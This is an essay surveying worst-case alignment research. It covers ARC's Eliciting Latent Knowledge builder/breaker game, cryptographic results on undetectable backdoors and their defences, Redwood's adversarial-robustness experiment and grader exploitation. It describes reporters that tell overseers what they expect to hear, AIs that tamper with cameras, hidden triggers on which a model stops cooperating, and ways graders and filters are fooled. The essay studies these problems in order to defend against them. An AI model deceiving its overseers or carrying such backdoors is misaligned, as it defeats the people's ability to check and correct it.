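Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer checks three others, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer then gives a wrong answer during training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

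The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer, who would check all hundred weaknesses. This observer still uses only human concepts, but so did the operator, so the reporter misses a trick only if the predictor missed it too. In that case the direct translator is also wrong, so the two reporters again do equally well in training. After training, the AI might corrupt the camera's memory through some property of transistors that no human understands, and the reporter that simulates the observer would say that all was well.

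If people don't understand enough, AI systems could help them understand more. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this safely. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, people use AI assistants to break hard questions into parts small enough to check, and then train better assistants on the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such schemes work as well as anyone could hope.

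The predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, whereas people get theirs from explanations and experiments. The breaker objects that nothing guarantees both methods can reach the same knowledge with the same resources. Training an AI that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more resources than training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

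A competitive method cannot use that many resources. With the resources it can use, people may never learn some of what the predictor has learned, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed people those resources allow will miss attacks based on what they haven't learned. The builder could still win by arguing that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can with similar resources, but Christiano and colleagues did not see how to argue this.

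The last attempt, called imitative generalization, uses gradient descent to improve people's understanding of the world. It looks for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people predict the videos best, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. People then adopt the new net and use it to label the training data.

The best net may have no variable for a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could predict the video very well but couldn't use the net to tell whether the diamond was in the vault. Or a variable might keep its old name but change its meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

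Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code that runs our universe. Finding ourselves in the code might take only a few years, much less time than discovering the code would have taken, and the right match might be obvious once somebody found it. But the builder needs to describe how people would recognise the right match for any net they might receive. Without that description, a search for a match could find another human simulator. Matching an unfamiliar model's variables to human concepts is called ontology identification, and most of the ELK work is about it.

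### A failure story that turned out to be impossible

Christiano had found the same weakness in imitative generalization earlier in 2021, in *My research methodology*, through a story that contained a mistake. In the story, an AI predicts videos by simulating the world atom by atom. The simulation includes the computer that stores the videos, so the AI can read them from the computer's simulated memory without ever needing to work out which atoms make up a person or a diamond.

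Imitative generalization looks for a model m that people find plausible and that lets them predict the data. One can write its score as

log P(data | m) + log P(m),

where P(data | m) measures how well m predicts the data and P(m) is how probable people thought m was beforehand. Suppose someone adds to m a statement h about which atoms make up the diamond. The first term does not change, because the atoms already predict the video. The second term can only fall or stay the same, because P(m and h) ≤ P(m). So the search has no reason to include h, and people end up with an excellent predictor that tells them nothing about the diamond.

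The mistake was to assume that a computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. It can't, because it would have to track every one of its own atoms, and storing each record takes many atoms. The story as Christiano had told it was therefore impossible, which gave him what he called a "temporary sigh of relief".

Christiano then repaired it. An AI that cannot simulate every atom has to describe parts of the world more roughly, but its description could still be at a lower level than ours or alien to us. Adding statements about diamonds could still make the model less probable without improving its predictions. He decided that something like this could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the method.

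A commenter asked why people wouldn't notice that they couldn't answer questions about things they cared about, and then make the AI look for a different model. One answer, suggested by Christiano's discussion of iterated amplification in the same post, is that people who give up a valuable model because they don't trust it are no longer competitive.

### Penalising the human simulator

Better data did not solve the problem, so the builder tries adding a penalty to the loss that is larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator.

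| What the builder penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | The breaker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The translator needs only a dictionary, but the simulator needs a whole model of a person | The dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of a person stays the same size |
| Computing time | The translator looks up answers that the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may be quick on the training examples, and looking things up in a huge net may be slow |
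| Use of the predictor's later calculations | The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it works out the final video | It may work out that nobody will notice a theft before it works out whether there is one |
| Working with many different predictors | A dictionary suits only one predictor, but the simulator needs only the video | The simulator could memorise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
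| Inconsistent answers across scenarios | Honest answers agree with each other without extra effort | A dishonest reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent |

Let K_H be the length of the shortest description of the human simulator, and let K_D(n) be the length of the shortest description of the direct translator when the predictor has n variables. The penalty on complexity favours the translator while K_D(n) is below K_H and the simulator once it is above. K_H does not depend on n, but K_D(n) has no obvious limit, so the penalty could work well on small predictors and fail on the larger ones that people have more reason to worry about.

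Alexander compares penalising reporters that work with many predictors to testing a Chinese translator with a recording of Klingon. An honest translator will not understand it, but a fraud will translate it as easily as anything else. The breaker answers that a clever fraud would recognise the Klingon and pretend to be confused.

The breaker did not clearly win two of these rounds. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some training data would make the penalty on computing time work, and they called their argument against consistency checks "far from watertight". They left both for further research.

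When a reader of *ARC's first technical report* asked whether combining several penalties would help, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that its methodology was not well suited to most such questions. It said that researchers who gave up on the worst case would need messier reasoning grounded in experiments. Worst-case analysis establishes whether a method ever fails, but not how often, so it cannot rank two methods that both fail in some case, even if one would nearly always work.

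### How fast is research on paper?

Christiano and colleagues say that they can test many training methods on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. They give no measurements, but other accounts of ARC's work fit the claim. In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022), Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, says that it is common to spend a day or two on one part of the process, such as looking for cases where an algorithm fails, and that he would start to worry after about three.

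From January to February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a prize contest for new approaches to ELK. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and judged them without training any models. Most explored ideas that ARC had already considered.

A round could take place in a comment thread. Ramana Kumar suggested training an AI to propose experiments whose results would surprise the vault's owner if someone had tampered with it. Xu replied that a capable AI could always find surprising experiments, even when nothing was wrong. It might know, for instance, that mixing a thousand particular chemicals would produce something nobody expected. If the owner allowed only experiments they understood, some tampering would go undetected. After further objections, Kumar agreed that the idea needed more thought. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some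 ELK proposals* includes Christiano's counterexamples to this and several similar proposals.

Toy cases also save time, because a method that must work everywhere has to work on them too. Xu gives an example with two cameras. Let d be true if the diamond is present, and let h₁ and h₂ be true if someone has hacked camera 1 or camera 2. Camera 1 shows a diamond when x is true, and camera 2 when y is true:

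x = d OR h₁

y = d OR h₂.

A reporter that answers d is honest. One that says the diamond is present whenever both cameras show it computes

x AND y = d OR (h₁ AND h₂),

which is wrong if the diamond is gone and someone has hacked both cameras. Now suppose that anyone who hacks one camera always hacks the other, so h₁ = h₂ = h. Both cameras then show d OR h. Swapping d and h leaves this formula unchanged, so nothing in it indicates which letter stands for the diamond.

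A few lines of algebra have produced an impossibility result. Xu responds by asking what the simplified version of the real situation leaves out. An experimenter working with a large network might need much longer to discover this question.

One commenter on *My research methodology* found the claim about speed misleading. Researchers can reject a method with a single story of how it fails, but to accept it they have to deal with every plausible story, which probably requires understanding how the method behaves in general. The commenter also worried that solutions would work on toy cases but fail on real ones.

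Christiano replied that researchers could move quickly until it became hard to think of failures, and that they were still a long way from that point. He suspected they would have an algorithm of roughly the right shape by then. His claim about speed therefore applies mainly to the early search for ideas. He expects practical work to need orders of magnitude more investment than theory, even if the theory produces a really good algorithm.

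Researchers can reject ideas quickly and still take a long time to find a solution. A researcher who first interned at the Alignment Research Center in 2022 wrote on its blog that the center's fastest theoretical progress since then had come in 2025.

### Does the game reject good ideas too soon?

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) recommends the game for clarifying confused concepts. In a comment on the post, alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued that the game can mislead people by encouraging them to accept one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

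Turner's example was an AI that first learns from human data and then receives rewards for approaching diamonds. A breaker might object that it could learn to pursue the reward signal instead of diamonds. Builders often conclude that simple reward training will not work, whereas Turner would ask which training conditions cause this failure and run experiments to find out.

Demski replied that the rules allow this. If the breaker challenges an assumption that people can test, the builder can test it next. The builder can also return to an abandoned idea when the others look worse. Turner accepted that he was criticising the game as he had seen people play it, not its ideal form. Demski admitted to a bias against experiments, because it is hard to know whether results from present systems will hold for much more capable ones. The people most attracted to the game may therefore be slow to run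 experiments.

Demski suggests that the builder can argue for a probability of success instead of success in the worst case. The breaker's examples then have to be likely enough to matter. If a plan needs at least one of ten coins to land heads, the breaker can point out that all ten might land tails. The chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be too risky when the stakes are high. With a billion coins, the builder can safely ignore the possibility.

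### Are the imagined models too simple?

Christiano agrees that real neural networks are unlikely to reason with one large Bayes net or simulate the world atom by atom, but he expects capable networks to do some things that resemble simple reasoning, such as deducing consequences and updating on evidence. He has not seen an alignment method that works because a model is complicated. People are more likely to find some part they can understand in a larger and messier network, but less likely to understand every part. He also rules out stories in which the model is too weak to speak a natural language or understand roughly what people want.

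Another commenter asked why the test case assumes that humans reason with a Bayes net, since people do not. Ajeya Cotra, who also worked on the ELK report, replied that beings who did think that way are logically and physically possible, and that we would not want alignment to fail for them. She added that the Bayes net was only the case the breaker had chosen for that round, and that the breaker could add complications later.

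Some of the scepticism comes from reading failure stories as predictions. Demski notes that someone new to the subject might think researchers are confident that AIs trained with rewards will seize control of their own reward signal. The researchers claim only that reward signals cannot rule this out. Demski adds that a plan that relied on AIs seizing control of the signal would be about as bad as one that relied on them not doing so.

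This argument justifies using strange cases to test methods that are supposed to work everywhere. It is less helpful to someone who wants a method for next year's models, because the messiness of real networks may delay a failure for a long time. Christiano and colleagues give a caricature in which a method that fails on a tidy Bayes net with 10⁹ parameters might keep working on a messy AI until it has 10¹². The counterexample would still be correct, but developers could safely use the method on networks up to a thousand times larger than the counterexample implies.

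### Working before the definitions are precise

Critics also object that nobody has defined a "plausible" failure story. Christiano considers the imprecision of the problem one big reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems. ARC also has no formal definition of what it means for a model to "know" something. It avoids the issue by using cases where the answer seems obvious, and expects to have made significant progress by the time anyone needs to argue about the definition.

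Christiano compares his stories to the hard cases that computer scientists use. Someone studying an algorithm for networks might ask what happens if the network is two dense clusters joined by only two links. They could list every point and link, but they rarely need to. Christiano can similarly specify the part of a story that matters, such as the exact order in which an imagined AI searches for proofs. He admits that the comparison is imperfect. Nobody can specify the whole world, so computer scientists have firmer grounds for deciding what counts as a hard case.

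Cryptography is his main precedent. He mentions the early stories about how someone might learn a secret, and also zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them formally. Cryptographers still use informal stories when they need a new definition of security.

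As Christiano acknowledges, most theoretical computer science gets through this stage quickly, but alignment has not. He attributes some of the difference to academic taste, since researchers tend to prefer problems they can formalise. He also pointed out in 2021 that very few people were taking his approach to alignment, so the field might not have spent unusually long on this stage. Cryptography shows that informal work can lead to precise definitions, but cryptographers could attack real ciphers while looking for those definitions, whereas ARC's breaker mostly attacks systems that do not exist yet.

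### When should a researcher abandon a method?

Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is convincing enough to go back to looking for a new algorithm. Shah was thinking of iterated amplification. Around 2016, people had already pointed out that it might struggle with translation if the people involved knew only one of the two languages. As far as Shah could tell, Christiano's later argument against the method was a clearer and more general version of the same objection, so Shah wanted to know what had changed.

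Christiano answered that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how iterated amplification might fail. In 2016 he hoped that the learning could happen inside the process, with people and their assistants working through the data in small pieces. But the intermediate results, such as summaries of each half of the data, may be too large for the model to memorise and may take too much computation to work out again each time it uses them.

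In mid-2017 he still thought something like iterated amplification could work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed fundamentally new ingredients. There was no clear moment when he abandoned it, because he sees no sharp line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it.

A loop that can take days on paper therefore took more than a year, although Christiano was doing mostly applied work for much of that time. It also took longer because he had only a vague idea of what a safe system would have to do and needed to work through many examples before he felt confident about it.

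## When do worst-case assumptions make a problem impossible?

In the 2021 discussion under Shlegeris's essay, Jacob Steinhardt objected that he expects most worst-case assumptions to make the problem entirely impossible. Steinhardt, whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions, doesn't reject all of them. He thinks they usually add a lot of difficulty, so researchers have to be careful about where they make them.

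Christiano accepts the risk that no method works in the worst case, writing in *My research methodology* that finding one "may just be an impossible task". Whether it is impossible depends on T, the set of conditions the method has to work under. For some choices of T, theorems establish whether such a method can exist.

### When the unseen answers could be anything

Steinhardt cited the no-free-lunch theorem from machine learning, whose simplest version can be proved by counting. A learner has seen the labels of some points and has to guess the labels of m others. Each label is 0 or 1 and any combination is possible, so there are 2^m ways to label the unseen points. Whatever the learner guesses for each unseen point, the guess is correct in half of these labellings. Averaged over all the labellings, the learner therefore gets half of the unseen points wrong, however it chooses its guesses.

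Suppose there are three unseen points and the learner guesses 0, 1, 1. The eight possible labellings divide up like this:

| Wrong guesses | Number of labellings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

The average number of wrong guesses is (0 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1)/8 = 1.5, or half of the three guesses. The labelling that makes all three wrong is 1, 0, 0, the opposite of the learner's guesses. Such a labelling exists for any learner that always makes the same guesses from the same data. If T contains every labelling, the learner's worst-case accuracy is therefore 0, no matter how many examples it has seen.

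Learners do much better in practice because the labels they have seen are usually related to the labels they haven't. The theorem also covers worlds where this is false, such as one where people will start calling every cat a dog tomorrow. Nobody finds that plausible, so it would not count as a failure story in Christiano's game. But a milder version of the problem remains in the SmartVault example. The honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers on every training example and different answers later, and nothing in the data indicates which of them training will produce.

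### The best worst case may still be useless

Steinhardt raised the theorem in reply to a commenter who had said that the worst case is often radically easier to think about than realistic cases. David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, drew almost the opposite conclusion from it, that worst-case problems are too easy. He argued that if every method does equally badly in the worst case, brute-force search is already optimal, and researchers have to look at average performance to make any progress.

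Steinhardt replied that people want an acceptable solution, and that the solution with the best worst case will usually be unacceptably bad. Dalrymple agreed. He wrote that the solution with the best worst case is usually easier to find than the one with the best average, but that a solution good enough in the worst case is harder to find than one good enough on average, and is typically impossible to find in machine learning.

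The labelling problem shows how both can be true. Consider a learner that ignores the data and tosses a coin for each unseen point. Whichever labelling is correct, it expects to get half of the points wrong. No learner has a better worst case, because errors that average one half over all labellings must be at least one half for some labelling. If f is the expected accuracy, then

max over a of min over t of f(a, t) = 1/2.

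So the coin-tosser has the best possible worst case, and it took no effort to find. But it is useless to anyone who needs 90% accuracy, and for them the problem has no worst-case solution.

Not building the AI gives a perfect worst-case score for avoiding deception, but Christiano excludes this option by requiring methods to be competitive. That requirement makes "good enough" hard to reach.

Whether a worst-case problem is impossible depends on the goal as well as the conditions. Another commenter pointed out that although nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, a learner can guarantee low regret, meaning that it does almost as well as the best fixed strategy in some comparison set. The commenter hoped that preventing a robot from deliberately murdering its owner would be a similarly sensible goal, but added that nobody yet knew whether it was feasible.

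### Hidden behaviour that inspection cannot find

Cryptography gives a more specific reason for pessimism about examining a finished model for signs of bad behaviour before using it, a strategy many people would like to rely on.

Testing alone will not find behaviour that is rare enough. Suppose inputs are 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, and a model misbehaves on exactly one of them. There are 2^100 possible inputs, or roughly 1.3 × 10^30. Testing a billion of them every second for a century would give about a 1 in 400 billion chance of finding the bad one.

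Reading the code would normally help, since a programmer can spot a line that checks for one special input. Obfuscation rewrites a program to prevent this. An indistinguishability obfuscator changes a program's code but not its behaviour. If two programs of the same size always behave alike, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a given piece of rewritten code came from. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) constructs such an obfuscator from mathematical assumptions that cryptographers had already studied at length. The guarantee is weaker than ensuring that the code reveals nothing more than running the program would, which Barak and colleagues showed in 2001 to be impossible for some programs, but it is strong enough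 to prevent a lot of inspection from working.

A neural network is also a program. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose methods depend on analysing a network's internals, concedes that standard analysis of this kind would be "hopeless in the worst case" if somebody obfuscated the weights. ARC therefore plans to watch networks while they train.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves related results about machine learning models. It studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only on inputs with a secret feature. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could keep a secret that let it get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

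The bank's ability to detect a backdoor depends on its access to the model. If it can only submit applications and look at the decisions, then every model has a backdoored version for which no efficient test can find even one application where its decision differs from the original's. If the bank also has the weights and the training data, the theorems cover much less. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors can be undetectable in that setting for two simple kinds of model, assuming that particular mathematical problems are hard.

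These results also limit what anyone can certify. Suppose a robustness test passes 99% of robust models. If no efficient algorithm can distinguish those models from backdoored ones, an efficient test must also pass about 99% of the backdoored models, because otherwise it would distinguish them. This limit applies to any efficient test that examines only the finished model.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the full-access result to a restricted class of deep networks and removes the condition about efficiency. For these networks, honest and tampered training produce almost the same distribution of networks. For example, if the distributions differ by 2%, someone who receives one network or the other with equal probability can guess which it is at most 51% of the time, even with unlimited computing power. Honestly trained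 networks of this type already contain pairs of different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. No efficient algorithm can find these pairs without the extra information that a dishonest trainer has.

These results do not imply that ordinary networks contain such backdoors. The networks in the full-access theorems have special structures, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the more general constructions that rely on obfuscation as far from practical. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defences that do not require detection, such as making the company prove that it followed the agreed training procedure, including its random choices. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody can find every hidden behaviour in every possible network by examining the finished weights.

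### When a defender can recognise the trigger

A defender may not need to find a backdoor in advance if they can recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, worked out when this is possible, using a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f, which labels each input 0 or 1.
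2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f on the trigger, but on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The order of the steps matters: the trigger is picked at random after the attacker has committed to f. Suppose instead that the attacker knew the trigger from the beginning, and that each function gives 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. The attacker could choose the f that gives 1 on the trigger, then make f* by moving the 1 to another random input. With either function, the defender would see a 1 in a random place and a random input that almost certainly gets a 0, and could only guess which function it had been given.

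With unlimited computing power, how often the defender can win depends on how flexible the functions are. This is usually measured by the VC dimension, d, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Any labelling of those d points could be the true one, so the defender faces the same problem there as the learner in the no-free-lunch theorem. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus something proportional to dε, or one half if that is larger. The defender can therefore win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

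The defender wins by retraining. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on a small sample of inputs, fits a new function to them, and checks the new function's output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with many samples and takes a majority vote. The backdoor affects so few inputs that most of the samples miss it, so most of the new functions behave like the original. If the majority output differs from the suspect function's, the input is probably the trigger. Putting d = 100 and ε = one in a million into the proof gives samples of about 200,000 inputs and a win rate of about 99.85%.

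This strategy can take exponentially long to run. If the functions can be learned efficiently from examples, there is also an efficient defence. But if obfuscators and certain other cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss on the class of all programs of reasonable size. This is a strong negative result because the defender can see both the complete code and the trigger, and the attacker does not choose the trigger.

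Some classes are much easier to defend. A decision tree computes its answer from a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one bit of the input. A branch with k questions receives a fraction 2^(−k) of random inputs. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 branches and f* may differ from f on at most a fraction 2^(−60) of inputs. The two trees disagree on every input that follows the same branches as the trigger in both trees, so those two branches must together contain at least 60 questions. In the original tree, a random trigger has less than a one in a million chance of landing on a branch with 30 or more questions, because 1,000 × 2^(−30) is about 0.0000009. The trigger's branch in the backdoored tree therefore almost certainly has more than 30 questions. The defender can detect the trigger by counting the questions on each input's branch and raising the alarm at 30.

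Christiano and colleagues prefer this kind of defence for alignment because it uses how the function works rather than its outputs on other inputs. They study backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which the trigger represents the inputs on which an AI stops cooperating. A defence that relies on retraining is less reassuring here because a similar training process produced the deception. They also point out that nothing in a real AI corresponds to choosing the trigger at random, since the bad behaviour would come from the training data and the model's design.

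That difference makes their positive results hard to apply. The negative result doesn't apply directly in practice either, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic obfuscator. Christiano and colleagues think it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense, and people already find networks hard to reverse-engineer. Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can see the whole training process. In the construction behind the negative result, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger.

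A more recent theorem supports the idea that the origin of a backdoor matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and recover the trigger. The defender can't find a rule that nobody can learn efficiently, but the model can't learn it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

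This is encouraging for one route by which bad behaviour could get into a model, and in some ways that route is the most like ordinary training. But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not provide them, and an attacker can make them rare. Developers who worry about deceptive AI have the same difficulty, because they would be looking for behaviour they have never seen.

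### An attempt to train away every failure

Steinhardt's objection included a testable forecast. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, was trying to make a language model so reliable that nobody could find an input on which it failed. Steinhardt expected full robustness to be impossible with the techniques then available. He also expected that nobody could defend against even a fairly restricted adversary while keeping good accuracy on ordinary tests. He was still excited about the project because he thought the team would learn interesting things by trying. He had once failed totally at a similar competition and considered the time well spent.

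Redwood chose an artificial task in which a model had to continue short pieces of fiction without ever writing that somebody got hurt. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, the lead author of the resulting paper, explained that the team trained a separate classifier to filter the text generator's output and left the generator unchanged. The system sampled continuations until the classifier accepted one. Contractors, some using a software tool, then searched for text that described an injury but would still pass the classifier, and the team trained the classifier on what they found.

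On ordinary prompts the filter worked very well. It reduced the proportion of injurious continuations from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, or one in 33,000, even before the adversarial training. The results against people who were trying to beat it were less impressive:

| Average time for a contractor to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the software tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
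| Without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The extra training did not harm performance on ordinary text, and the contractors' work took about twice as long. One reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. Ten more doublings would have turned 26 minutes into about 18 days, which is still not long for a determined attacker, let alone a capable AI. Redwood later acknowledged that it had fallen well short of a system that never failed.

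Steinhardt was right about full robustness. The experiment did not really test his claim about restricted adversaries, because the contractors could write whatever they liked. It also shows only that one team failed with the methods of 2022, not that the task is impossible. Redwood went on to try simpler settings with Steinhardt as an adviser, and gave up after several months of disappointing progress. He later blamed the execution rather than the choice of problem, and thought the team should have noticed sooner that its approaches would not work.

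Others found the same gap between average and worst-case performance in much stronger systems. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reported that even superhuman game-playing programs were highly vulnerable to opponents who looked for their weaknesses, and suggested that worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind average-case ability. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from when GPT-4 was a leading model, describes chatbots that seemed aligned in normal use but answered forbidden questions once someone rephrased them.

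That is still roughly the position in 2026. Models have become far more capable, and developers surround them with filters and monitoring that make attacks slower and more expensive. But persistent attackers still find ways through, and nobody can offer a worst-case guarantee for a large language model. Even the field's standard toy problem, recognising a picture after someone has changed each pixel by a tiny amount, remained largely unsolved in 2025. This fits Steinhardt's view that this worst-case assumption is too strong for known methods, but it leaves open whether alignment needs the assumption.

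### Designs that go looking for mistakes

Alex Turner argued in late 2022 that researchers create much of the need for worst-case robustness themselves, through the designs they choose to study.

The design he had in mind has one part that proposes plans and another that grades them, and the system carries out the plan with the highest grade. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in a billion is bad but fools the grader into giving it full marks. If the system considers a thousand random plans, the chance of including one of these is about one in a million, so the grader is good enough. If the system considers a trillion, it will find about a thousand of them, and they will rank at or near the top. The grader then has to be right about practically every possible plan, a worst-case standard that no known classifier meets.

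Turner compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first cares about doing whatever their mother would judge to be hard work, while the second cares about working hard. The first child has a reason to look for ways to fool her, so her judgement has to withstand that child's best attempts, whereas the second has no use for them. Turner concluded that developers should try to train AIs like the second child, which pursue the goal itself, and should not build an AI that wants high grades and then try to make the grader perfect.

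His argument applies directly to Christiano's unaligned benchmark, which searches for highly rated plans. It also explains why weak graders are a serious problem for other proposals. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* predicted that exploitability would cause many kinds of alignment proposals to fail.

An AI of the second sort still has to choose between plans, and its judgement will have flaws too. If it searched a trillion plans for the best one, it might well pick one that seemed best only because of those flaws. Turner answers that an AI which really wanted the goal would not want to be fooled, so if it understood the danger it would avoid searching in that way. This seems right for an AI that already has the intended goal and knows its own weaknesses. The difficulty is in training such an AI, because a network that gets good grades might have learned to want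 either the goal or the grades. The ELK builder and breaker were arguing about this same ignorance of what a network learns, and it remains whether or not the finished AI searches for adversarial plans.

If searching very hard against a grader produces more capable systems, competition will lead some developers to do it. Turner's argument therefore removes one condition from T only if other designs can be as capable.

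### Is egregious misalignment avoidable in principle?

Christiano is optimistic because his target is narrow. He wants a training method that does not produce an AI that schemes against its makers. He does not need correct answers on every input, or a way to inspect any network he is given.

His comparison with a malicious compressed file shows why that might be easier. The program that unpacks the file only has to write out the contents without executing them, and if it does that properly, no file can make it record keystrokes. Nobody has to decide whether the file's author meant harm, which could be as hard as recognising an obfuscated backdoor. In the notation used earlier, one careful unpacking program can pass even if T contains every possible file. But no bridge design passes if T contains every possible load because, as one commenter observed, a heavy enough load will bring down any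 bridge, however well engineers build it.

The comparison between unpacking a file and training a network is weakest because a developer can unpack a file without ever running what is inside. Developers train a network in order to run it and act on its output, so they cannot avoid the danger in the same way.

Christiano gives several other reasons in *My research methodology*. In his experience, theoretical problems end surprisingly often in either a solution or a clear understanding of why there isn't one. He has seen no good reason why alignment should be impossible. Modern machine learning consists largely of simple algorithms that look good on paper and then work at scale, and he thinks an alignment method could be like that too. He also felt he had made a lot of progress in the previous ten years, and he had started with a much lower estimate of his chances.

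In 2021 he estimated a 25 to 50% chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. He based this on a "soup of optimistic intuitions", thought it would be crazy to be confident because of them, and listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the approach. His estimate is a reason to try, but a weak argument against Steinhardt, who could accept the upper figure and still think the attempt has a 50% chance of failing.

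Christiano originally called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure. Yudkowsky objected that it is the default and feared that Christiano's phrase would mislead people. A newcomer at an AI company might read it and conclude that a large model trained to please human raters would be safe unless someone added unusual code to make it dangerous. Yudkowsky also thought the comparison with insecure software understated the problem, because programmers often write insecure code but know what secure code would look like, whereas nobody could even outline the code for training a powerful AI that avoided this failure.

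Christiano changed the wording because more than one reader had found it misleading, but he kept the claim. He did not accept that if optimising almost anything leads to a result, people's actual attempts to build useful AI must lead to it too. Another commenter defended him with the bridge analogy, arguing that most physically possible bridges would fall down at once, but that anyone could reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stay up, because engineers don't choose their designs at random. Yudkowsky replied that this relies on someone being able to sketch a bridge that stands, and that nobody could do the equivalent for AI. Someone asked in a further comment whether bridges hadn't in fact fallen down quite often for thousands of years, until builders had seen enough of them to develop exact models.

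Yudkowsky's point is a strong one against expecting safety by default. It bears less on whether a worst-case method exists, because people could not sketch public-key cryptography either until shortly before they invented it. Christiano's intuition that the failure must be preventable may be correct, but it does not provide a design that prevents it.

They disagreed less about the worst-case question than the exchange suggests. Christiano said that his hopes for new alignment techniques lowered his estimate of the total alignment risk by perhaps 25 to 50%. More of his disagreement with Yudkowsky came from his view that improvised methods would probably work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. Someone could therefore share most of his optimism and still agree with Steinhardt that a worst-case solution is unachievable.

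Nobody has proved that a competitive method against egregious misalignment is impossible, and the theorems about labels and backdoors do not show this. A commenter on Christiano's post recommended working like Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist known for impossibility results about networks of computers. She and her colleagues would try to prove that a task was impossible until they got stuck, then try to find an algorithm for it until they got stuck again. She advised against working only on the impossibility proof, because the task might be possible.

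## What can be done when the full worst case is out of reach?

Researchers who can neither find a worst-case method nor prove that none exists can work on an easier problem. A method a is a worst-case solution if its quality, f(a, t), reaches the threshold c under every condition t in T. Researchers can change what f measures, remove conditions from T, or add a little random noise to each condition before judging the result. These changes make some impossible problems solvable, but each gives up a different part of the guarantee.

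### Comparing a learner with the best available expert

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a guarantee of accurate predictions, but it still allows a guarantee of low regret, which here means predicting almost as well as the best of a fixed set of experts.

Suppose a company has N automated monitors that judge whether an AI's actions are safe. In each round the company follows one monitor's verdict and then finds out how badly every monitor did, as a loss between 0 and 1. A standard algorithm has three steps:

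1. Give every monitor a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a monitor at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
3. Multiply each monitor's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is its loss in that round and η is a small positive number.

Let L be the company's expected total loss and L* the total loss of the best monitor. In this calculation only, T is the number of rounds. The weights add up to N at the start. At the end they add up to at least e^(−ηL*), because that is the best monitor's own weight. In a round where the company's expected loss is m, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma implies that the total weight shrinks to at most e^(−ηm + η²/8) times what it was. Over all the rounds, therefore,

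e^(−ηL*) ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound is then

L − L* ≤ √((T ln N)/2).

With 10 monitors and 10,000 rounds, this is √(10,000 × 2.303/2), or about 107. If the best monitor makes 200 mistakes, the company should expect at most about 307. The bound grows slowly with the number of monitors, so even a million would raise it only from 107 to about 263.

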